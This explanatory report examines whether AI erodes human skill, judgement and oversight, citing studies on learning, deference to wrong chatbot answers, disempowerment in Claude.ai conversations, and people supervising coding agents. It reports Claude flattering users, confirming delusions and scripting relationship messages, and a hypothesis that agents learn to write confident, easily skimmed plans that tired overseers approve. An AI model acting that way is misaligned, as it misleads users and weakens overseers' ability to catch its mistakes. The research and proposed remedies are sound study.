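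Neither survey can show that AI caused anything. A student may use AI more because she already finds statistics hard. Another may have a job that leaves her less time to study, so she would delegate more and learn less than her classmates even if AI did her no harm. Both surveys also rely on people's own accounts of their thinking, which can be wrong. The Turkish pupils, for example, misjudged how much they had learned. The workers in Lee's survey described how hard they had thought about particular tasks, and that effort can change from day to day without any change in skill.

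Researchers could test the cycle by giving people the AI back after the unaided test. If Choudhuri and colleagues are right, the people whose skills had suffered most should then use it more than before.

### People who learned more with AI

In some studies, people who had used AI did better without it than people who had never used it. Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people for *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Everyone studied the same material, but only some could use AI. In a supervised test without AI, those who had used it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A smaller gain remained a week later. The AI group was more likely to break the rules in the first test, which might explain part of the difference. According to Fan, the people who gained most had asked the AI to explain ideas,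 while those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

Some workers also keep what they have learned with AI. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the assistant went down, the agents who had used it kept some of their improvement. They had apparently picked up the best agents' ways of talking to customers. Outages are a useful test because the agents don't choose when they happen. But the study covered one kind of work at one company, and nobody tested the agents after months without AI.

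Doctors may learn from AI too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with detection software later did better on their own than doctors who had trained without it. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

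AI can also coach people while they do all the work themselves. Fan describes an experiment in which 968 people practised replying with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and advised them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large effect. But learners can also get too little help. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who got only questions to reflect on were much less likely to revise their work than those who got specific advice. Beginners often did not know what to do with the questions.

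Averages across many studies are also favourable. Fan cites one analysis in which ChatGPT raised performance by an average of 0.7 standard deviations, and another, of mathematics education, that found a benefit of 0.42. But the second analysis warned of substantial publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals publish studies that find a benefit more readily than studies that don't. The true benefit may be smaller.

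Better performance doesn't always mean more learning, as the Turkish practice scores show. Fan reports that reviews that separate the two find a short-term boost but leave unclear how much of it carries over to other work.

The same reviews also found that only a small minority of studies provide strong evidence of cause and effect. Fan also cites a review of 56 studies, which found that people learned most from designs that left them largely in control, but only 21% of those studies met minimum standards for sample size.

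### Which uses, tasks and people

People who ask AI for answers tend to learn less than people who ask it for explanations. This is one of the more consistent findings, and it holds for the programmers, for Liu and colleagues' work on fractions and for Contractor and Reyes's students. But Fan points out that no experiment has randomly assigned how people think while they use AI. Researchers have randomised only the tools, and a person can read a hint without thinking or check a complete answer line by line. The evidence that a better-designed tool can prevent harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that people would learn more if told to use an ordinary chatbot wisely.

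*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 study of logic puzzles, shows why it is hard to tell whether using AI weakens people's skills. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. The AI may have held them back, or weaker players may have been more likely to ask for help.

The task probably matters because a finished answer teaches more in some kinds of work than in others. A good reply to an angry customer gives a support agent an example to imitate, and the customer's reaction shows whether it worked, but the answer to a maths problem shows a pupil almost nothing about how to solve the next one. Tsipursky offers a similar explanation but notes that nobody has tested it directly.

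Beginners often get the most immediate help from AI, as the customer support agents and the less experienced Norwegian doctors did. They also have the most to learn, so they can lose the most by skipping practice. But experienced people can also learn less with AI when the material is new to them. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI users scored lower on average at every level of coding experience, because the library was new to all of them. Weaker performers also don't always get the most help. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of small businesses in Kenya in which advice from GPT-4 improved results for owners who were already doing well and worsened results for those who were not.

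### Effects over years

The experiments cover minutes, weeks or at most a few months, while the forecast concerns decades. In one of the longest follow-ups that Fan describes, André Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way, which suggests that the harm can outlast a single session.

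*PAUSE* (2026) describes a study in which Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily answer. Fan adds that their scores then fell on supervised tests of what they remembered and rose on unsupervised ones. Students getting AI to do their homework would produce this pattern, though other changes in those years may have contributed.

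*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that people on a competitive programming site improved less than others if their practice suggested that AI was doing the work for them. Those who seemed to use AI as a supplement showed no such shortfall. The change in how people practised came from new users, not from established users adopting AI. This fits the worry that people will never acquire some skills, but the researchers inferred AI use from patterns of practice and could not show that it was the cause.

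Skill loss has been studied over longer periods with older technology. In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila, now at the Hanken School of Economics in Helsinki, published a study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than ten years. Lenharo reports that when they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. People can evidently lose a professional skill after long enough without using it. The study does not show how quickly this happens with AI, or how long the accountants would have needed to relearn the work.

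Multiplying the 17% from one maths lesson by the number of lessons in a school career would be a mistake. The harm might wear off within days, as it may have in the colonoscopy studies, or pupils might catch up before an exam. It might also grow, because a pupil who doesn't understand fractions will struggle with algebra. Records of AI use can't show which of these happens, because they contain what people ask for, not what they can do alone.

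Fan proposes following people who agree to share their AI records, testing them regularly without AI, and randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. The tests should include unfamiliar problems and a delay of weeks or months. Comparing different kinds of AI help would also avoid the need to recruit people willing to go without AI for years, which will be increasingly hard.

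## Do people hand over their judgement as well as their effort?

A pupil who can do fractions may still write down whatever a chatbot tells her. Tests of unaided skill miss this deference because researchers take the AI away before the test starts. To measure it, researchers have to leave the AI in place and see what people do when it is wrong, or when people ask it a question that only they themselves can settle.

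### How often people follow wrong answers

The experiments behind the phrase "cognitive surrender" used puzzles that tempt people into a quick mistake. Gizmodo's *Cognitive surrender is a new and useful term* gives an example: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The right answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100.

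In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people in a university laboratory seven such puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the rest could ask ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. They then accepted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Those working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one.

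The 80% makes the chatbot look more influential than it was, because many people would have made the same mistakes without it. The fall in accuracy is a better guide. Across all the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer, accuracy was 14.3 points lower than among people working alone. But people consulted it on only 52.8% of those puzzles, so the loss when they did was about

14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points

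assuming that the chatbot made no difference when people didn't ask it anything.

The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those working alone. Getting more wrong answers from it didn't noticeably lower the rating. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persisted when the advice was wrong and people had a financial reason to be accurate.

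### What made people more careful

Shaw and Nave ran another experiment online with 450 people. Some participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer. They also learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved when the AI had the right answer | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved when the AI had the wrong answer | 30.7% | 45.5% |
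| Wrong AI answers rejected by people who consulted it | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Pay and feedback more than doubled the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected. People who got them also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of it. But its wrong answers still lowered their scores by about 19 points compared with working alone, more than the 12-point drop in the group that got neither. They were trying harder and solved more puzzles by themselves, so their scores had further to fall. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because everyone got both or neither.

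In a different group, a 30-second time limit made people worse at the puzzles but didn't clearly change how often they followed wrong advice. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it. Those who did well on a short intelligence test resisted wrong advice better in the laboratory experiment, but not in the one with the time limit.

Slowing people down may also help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's wrong predictions when they had to think before getting help, for instance by waiting for its explanation.

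"Surrender" is a strong word for what Shaw and Nave observed. It implies that people accepted the chatbot's answers without scrutiny, but the experiments recorded only people's answers, not how they reached them. Some may have read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing. Participants also had little reason to suspect that somebody had tampered with ChatGPT.

### When an answer becomes a belief

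Accepting a wrong answer to a puzzle about widgets has few consequences. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, are concerned with answers that people go on to live by. They describe three conditions for belief offloading:

- a person adopts a belief because of what an AI told her
- she reasons from it or acts on it
- she keeps doing so later and in other situations.

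In one example of belief offloading, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. He becomes a regular there and comes to see himself as the sort of person who shops at Waitrose, although his own values and his friends would have led him to the cheaper Aldi. It would not have been belief offloading if he had asked only for prices and distances and then chosen Aldi himself.

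The paper is conceptual, with no experiment, so it doesn't show how often any of this happens. It also treats all three conditions as necessary but later says that the first two may be enough. And people have always got most of their beliefs from others. Hardly anyone has checked that the Earth goes round the Sun. Guingrich and colleagues answer that a chatbot creates and frames claims instead of just passing them on, but a persuasive teacher does that too.

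Shaw and Nave could have tested at least the third condition by asking their participants a month later how long the 100 machines would take. If those who had accepted the chatbot's wrong answer still believed it, and applied the same reasoning to new puzzles, the chatbot would have changed more than one response.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* studies how people use a chatbot in their own lives. Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled about 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They couldn't see what users valued or what most of them did afterwards, so they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A doctor has this potential too, because patients depend on her for diagnoses and prescriptions, but she usually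 acts for their benefit.

Each conversation got a rating of none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI leaves a small factual error uncorrected. | It supports a doubtful belief. | It confirms a delusion or makes up information. |
| Value judgements | The user sometimes asks for its opinion. | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong. | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to it. |
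| Actions | The user asks for advice on small decisions. | The user regularly hands over some important decisions. | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. |

Sharma and colleagues used the same four levels to rate what they call amplifying factors, which may make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves. The factors were treating the AI as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it to get through the day, and being vulnerable, for example after a bereavement.

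Claude models did nearly all of the rating. A small one, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233, about 7% of the sample. If it found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, it also looked for signs that this had actually happened, such as the person regretting having sent a message the AI wrote. It then summarised the conversations so that software could group similar ones and the researchers could study the patterns without reading private chats.

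To check Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is a loose standard, because a model that rated everything "mild" would meet it for every answer except "severe". In a separate check, Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations in which Opus found moderate or severe potential, so the study probably missed some of these conversations.

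### What people asked Claude to decide

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three kinds, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe signs of vulnerability, which are not one of the three kinds, appeared in about one in 300.

Small percentages can still describe a lot of conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider 100 million a day a conservative figure for a large chatbot. At that scale there would be

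100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs, or nearly 28 million a year. These are conversations, not people, and somebody in a crisis may have many of them. The calculation also assumes that the other chatbot and its users behave like Claude and its users.

The rates behind these averages vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The share was under 1% in software development, where people rarely ask the AI to judge their character. Software development made up about 40% of all use.

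In many of the relationship conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. Other users asked Claude to write their romantic messages, and it gave them the exact words and emojis and told them to wait three or four hours before replying. Users nearly always asked for these judgements and scripts, and rarely argued with them.

In conversations with potential for distorted beliefs, the most common cause was flattery. Claude emphatically agreed, for example, that the user was under surveillance or had a divine mission. These conversations usually escalated as each side built on what the other had said. They are worrying but weak evidence of deference, because the user often had the belief first and Claude went along with it. The ratings for value judgements and actions are closer to what people mean by handing over judgement, and severe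 cases of both were rarer.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual disempowerment through distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and through distorted actions in 0.018%. Some people had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of a conspiracy theory Claude had supported, and most still believed it. Some who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case of actual disempowerment through value judgements in the December sample, but someone who has adopted an AI's values may never notice.

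### How far to trust these figures

Very rare events are hard to count with an imperfect rater. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, the study would report a rate of 0.05% even if there were no severe cases. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low, although the screening should have removed many harmless conversations. The study could also miss real cases, because Claude models were judging Claude's replies, and a model that tends to write flattering replies may also fail to recognise them as flattery.

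Each rating covers a single conversation, so someone who asks a chatbot small questions in forty separate conversations a day could look independent in each one. The researchers also couldn't see most of what happened after people closed the chat. They therefore think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably a minimum, but they can't be sure because they had tested this part of the rating on only a handful of real examples.

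All the conversations came from one company's product, and other chatbots attract different people and flatter them to different degrees. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions for rating conversations, so OpenAI or Google could run the same study.

They also looked for a trend, using more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations fairly soon. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. People also talked more about high-risk subjects such as relationships over that period, but this can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

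New versions of Claude came out at about the time of the sharp rise, but the increase was spread over months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or the sample may have changed, because as AI made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would have clicked the thumbs down over broken code, leaving a larger share of personal conversations. The trend is therefore a reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't show that people in general were handing over more of their judgement.

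Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which people had actually come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. The share was well below average when people had adopted value judgements that weren't their own or acted against their values, probably because many had come to regret it.

This matters because AI companies use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which of several replies people will like best, on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Picking the replies it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering ones were. On this evidence, ordinary training doesn't make the problem much worse, but it may do little to solve it.

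### Why it can be sensible to defer

A more innocent explanation for the high approval is that people were getting good advice. Someone who defers to a better judge makes fewer mistakes, and it would be odd to call that a loss. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

Their own results support the point. Their chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for those working alone. If the chatbot is right with probability q, and people use it as they did in the laboratory, they break even when

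71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) = 45.8

which gives a q of about 0.36. The chatbot could be wrong more than 60% of the time and still leave people no worse off. This is partly because the puzzles were chosen to trip people up. On questions that people usually get right by themselves, a chatbot that bad would do a lot of harm.

The case for deferring to AI became stronger in October 2026, when Microsoft published a study of medical diagnosis in *Science*. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test. The AI system or the doctor starts with a short summary that doesn't give away the diagnosis, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to an answer. A separate program supplies the results from the full case report, or makes up realistic ones if the report has none.

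Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general physicians who could look things up were right on 36%. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

Suppose a doctor and the AI each diagnose 100 of the very hard cases, and their mistakes are independent. Only the AI will be right in about 0.83 × 0.64 × 100 = 53 cases, and only the doctor in about 0.17 × 0.36 × 100 = 6. If she keeps her own diagnosis whenever they disagree, she will be right for those 6 patients and wrong for the 53. In practice the same cases are often hard for both, but the AI's lead is so large that she would still be wrong more often than right when only one of them has the correct diagnosis.

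The comparison somewhat favours the AI because the study left out the specialists or teams who usually handle cases this difficult, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). IT之家 also reported that much of the improvement came from better underlying models, so the advantage may not be limited to Microsoft's system. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that a simulation can't establish whether patients do better, and that Microsoft is planning a hospital study.

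Even so, a general physician who refused to consult such a system on a baffling case would need a good reason. Deferring to AI makes sense in diagnosis because there is a correct answer that somebody can often confirm later, for instance with a biopsy. Doctors can therefore build a record of when the AI is right, much as Shaw and Nave's participants did when they got feedback. That record wouldn't show whether doctors can still catch the AI's remaining mistakes.

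### When there is no better judge

A record of accurate diagnoses is weak evidence that an AI can tell a patient what to want. Suppose a treatment would give a 75-year-old woman six more months to live but keep her in hospital for two of them. The AI may predict both figures better than her doctor, but whether the treatment is worth having depends on how she wants to spend the time. People are often unsure what they want, and a chatbot can help by asking good questions. Sharma and colleagues' scale doesn't count this against it. The chatbot might even guess her choice correctly, but only she could confirm it.

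Many personal questions also depend on facts the AI doesn't have. When someone asks whether her boyfriend loves her, the chatbot's only information about him is what she has typed, while she has met him herself. The distorted beliefs that Sharma and colleagues found were most often about what other people were thinking, and Claude had no obvious advantage over the user in judging that.

The limited experimental evidence doesn't suggest that people gain much by deferring to AI on personal matters. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice, but doing so did not improve their well-being. They also cite research by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering AI made people less willing to repair a real quarrel.

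The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* can't distinguish good deference from bad. A shy man might ask Claude to word a dinner invitation, like the result and send it. He may have expressed his feelings better than he could have alone, but he could get the same rating as a man who sends a message he doesn't mean. The 8% figure for relationships and lifestyle therefore measures how often people may be handing over their judgement, and an unknown share of them may be right to do so.

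Deference can also be sensible for each person and still make a group worse off. Suppose five doctors have to decide whether a tumour is malignant. Each is right 80% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the majority decides. The panel is then right with probability

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

Now give all five the same AI, which is right 90% of the time. Each doctor improves by following it, from 80% to 90%. But the panel gets worse, falling from 94% to 90%, because all five now make the same mistakes. (Real doctors learn from the same textbooks and share some mistakes already, so the true loss would be smaller. If the AI were right more than 94% of the time, the panel would gain as well.)

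The same thing could happen to beliefs. Guingrich and colleagues point out that most users of these systems rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so an update to one of them could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. The effect would be larger if people had also asked the chatbot which news sources to trust, because they would then adopt further beliefs from those sources without questioning them. Checking whether each user had a good reason to trust the chatbot would not reveal the shift, because every user might have one.

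The panel can use the AI and keep its independence if each doctor writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The panel then has five separate opinions to compare with the AI's, and a case on which all five doctors disagree with the AI is an obvious one to look at again.

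## Can people still check AI's work and take decisions back?

Doctors who check an AI against their own written diagnoses can catch its mistakes only while they still know how to diagnose a tumour. If they stop practising because the AI is usually right, they will lose the skill they need when it is wrong. This is the most direct way that deskilling can lead to loss of control, and people were writing about it nearly 40 years before ChatGPT.

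### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operators to watch the computer and take over when something went wrong.

When something has gone wrong, the operator needs more skill than usual, but she has had less practice than operators used to get. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few well-timed actions, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. An operator who is out of practice overshoots, so the process swings back and forth around the target, and she can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or her own corrections.

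An operator who takes over in an emergency also has to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but in an emergency there is no time for that.

Watching an automated system is no easier, because after about half an hour even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer uses more information than the operator and makes better decisions, the operator can only judge whether those decisions look acceptable.

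Operators in 1983 had mostly learned their jobs by running plants manually. Bainbridge noted the concern that automated systems relied on skills that later operators would never acquire. She suggested having operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practice on simulators. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

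### Flight 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the final report by France's air accident investigator, the BEA, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

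The speed readings were correct again within about a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

The BEA found that the co-pilots had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. It recommended regular exercises in manual flying and stall recovery. The stall warning also contributed to the accident. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected it as invalid, and came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Automation has helped to make flying much safer overall, so the accident is a reason to keep pilots in practice, not to remove autopilots.

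### Automation bias

The pilots of Flight 447 got into trouble after the autopilot stopped working, but people can also make mistakes while a machine is running normally. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests, or to assume that all is well because it has raised no alarm, despite evidence to the contrary. A pharmacist shows automation bias if she hands out ten times the usual dose because the screen shows a green tick, or if she misses a dangerous combination of drugs because the software didn't warn her.

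The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay alert to automation bias and override the system, but it can't guarantee that they will do so.

### Does oversight wear people out?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and say that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to approve its actions and foresee what might go wrong while trying to get her own work done. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she starts to approve them out of habit. She also gets less practice at the work itself, and so becomes worse at spotting mistakes.

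They add that if developers treat approval as a sign of success and train their systems on it, agents may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim. Tired people would approve these plans even more readily, creating a feedback loop.

The best-supported part of this argument is that supervisors get into the habit of approving AI's work. The claim that they lose their skills is less certain, because studies of how well people work without AI have had mixed results, and the paper relies partly on the disputed brain recordings from MIT. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and a test by Sharma and colleagues counts slightly against it. Using a preference model to choose the replies people would like best did not make disempowering replies much more common.

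Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This is a real difference, and it shows that overseeing an agent is harder, but people may still be able to learn to do it.

The paper proposes six groups of remedies. It contains no experiments of its own, but there is some evidence for each group from elsewhere.

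| Remedy | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The user records her own view before she sees the agent's. | In experiments with AI advice, people followed fewer wrong answers, but they may like such systems less. |
| Fewer, better-chosen decisions | She reviews a finished batch of work, not every step. | Usage data suggest that people look harder at whole plans. |
| Monitoring | An auditor plants errors to see if she finds them. | Airports test baggage screeners this way. |
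| Training | She regularly does the task without AI. | Airlines train pilots this way. |
| Scheduling | She takes breaks and changes tasks. | Attention to rare events fades within about half an hour. |
| Role design | She gains from catching errors, not from approving quickly. | Pay and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong answers that Shaw and Nave's participants rejected. |

None of this evidence comes from studies that followed people over months of supervising agents. Some of the monitoring ideas are new proposals, such as checking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. Monitoring also has drawbacks, as the paper acknowledges. An employer could use the records to judge staff, and staff who know that someone is timing their reviews can leave a file open without reading it.

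### What people do when they supervise agents

The best data on supervision come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask for permission by default before running each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for a whole piece of work.

Most commands are harmless, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them, and a programmer may reject a safe plan because she wants something else. Still, the gap suggests that people pay more attention when they have something meaningful to decide.

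To find out whether people were checking, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue or habit may explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but a loss of skill can't, because people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like in an afternoon. Most testers missed the command even when they were fresh. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a real database. Anthropic also had a reason to publish unflattering figures about people, because it was explaining why an automated check would replace users' approval as the default. Even so, the true detection rate would have to be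 several times higher for this to be reliable oversight.

Many Claude Code users had already stopped checking each step. By June 2026, nearly half of those who used it from the command line had written rules that let it run almost anything without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

People supervise AI differently as they gain experience with it. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), compared new users of Claude Code with people who had used it hundreds of times. The Decoder reports that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

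So experienced users seem to move from approving every step to watching and stepping in, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people simply stop caring. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* points out that part of the change may come from settings, because users have to change the default before they can stop approving each action. People who disliked the agent would also have given up long before their 750th session. The number of interruptions also doesn't show how many of the agent's serious mistakes people caught.

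### Better AI or weaker checking?

The housing office's falling override rate could not show whether the software had improved or the checking had weakened. Planted errors can, because the auditor knows how many there are. If o is the share of real drafts that officers correct and c is the share of planted errors they catch, then

share of real drafts that are wrong ≈ o / c

Suppose officers correct 2% of drafts and catch 80% of the planted errors. About 2.5% of drafts are then wrong, and 0.5% of all drafts get through with uncaught errors. A year later, officers correct only 1%. If they still catch 80% of planted errors, the AI has improved, and about 0.25% of drafts get through with errors. If they now catch only 20%, about 5% of drafts are wrong and 4% of all drafts get through with errors.

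The formula works only if officers change drafts because the drafts are wrong, and if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. For Claude Code, dividing the 3% of requests that users rejected by the testers' catch rate of 13.6% would imply that 22% of commands were dangerous, which is implausible. People evidently reject commands for many other reasons.

Auditors also need to plant enough errors to measure the catch rate accurately. If the true catch rate is 80%, the rate measured with 100 planted errors will usually be within about 8 points of it. With 20, the margin grows to about 18 points.

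Planting many errors in a test creates a different problem. It will make checking look better than it normally is, because people search better when there is more to find. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for tools in simulated X-ray pictures of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Wolfe's figures are also somewhat reassuring, because people missed fewer targets in total when targets were rare. They missed 3.5 per 100 pictures when half the pictures contained targets and 0.3 when only 1% did, even though they missed a much larger share of the rare targets. Similarly, a very accurate AI can leave the public safer than before even if its supervisor is bad at catching its mistakes. Her poor checking becomes a problem if the AI suddenly gets worse or if its rare mistakes are disastrous.

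Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Airports show screeners fake weapons on their screens, but avoid this loss of trust by telling them straight away that the weapon was fake.

### Software, where the handover has gone furthest

Programmers have handed over more of their work to AI than people in almost any other profession. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's production code before the company released Claude Code in February 2025, according to The Decoder. By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's code contributions.

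That figure measures who writes the code, not who decides what to build or who checks it. The volume is more worrying. Infobae reported from Anthropic's October share filing that the company's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 would now be responsible for 4,500. To read them all in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she would have to read ten lines a minute and do nothing else. She can't be checking the code the way she would once have checked a colleague's work, though some of it needs little attention and automatic tests catch many faults.

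Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is a reasonable shortcut if the tests cover the right things.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision. The company's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. "Led" means that Claude drove the work rather than just helping with it, but doesn't imply that it worked alone or chose the company's goals. "Under human supervision" means that people remained in charge of the work, but it doesn't specify how closely they checked it. A programmer who approves 97 out of 100 requests is supervising whether or not she reads them.

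Anthropic treats its ability to oversee agents and intervene in what they do as a separate measurement from the share of work that Claude leads. This is sensible, because that share could double while supervision got either better or worse. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures.

METR, an outside group, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI explained much of the speedup. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most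 of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but other people can't check how it reached them.

Undoing a change to software is unusually easy because programmers keep old versions and can restore them in minutes. Taking the coding work back from AI would be harder, because no staff could write 45 times as much code by hand and Anthropic would have to accept doing much less. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the filing describes AI that builds better AI as the core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Even if a company in that position could take the work back, it might never choose to.

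### Utah's staged handover

Utah has tried to plan in advance how to hand some prescribing over to AI. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), published in the health care magazine Becker's on 5 October, reported that the state would let an AI from the company Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and gels. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

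| Patients | What physicians do | If the AI prescribes the wrong treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription in advance | A physician can stop it. |
| Up to the 500th | Review the decisions afterwards | A physician can correct it, but the patient may have started using it. |
| After that | Check a weekly sample | Probably no physician sees it. |

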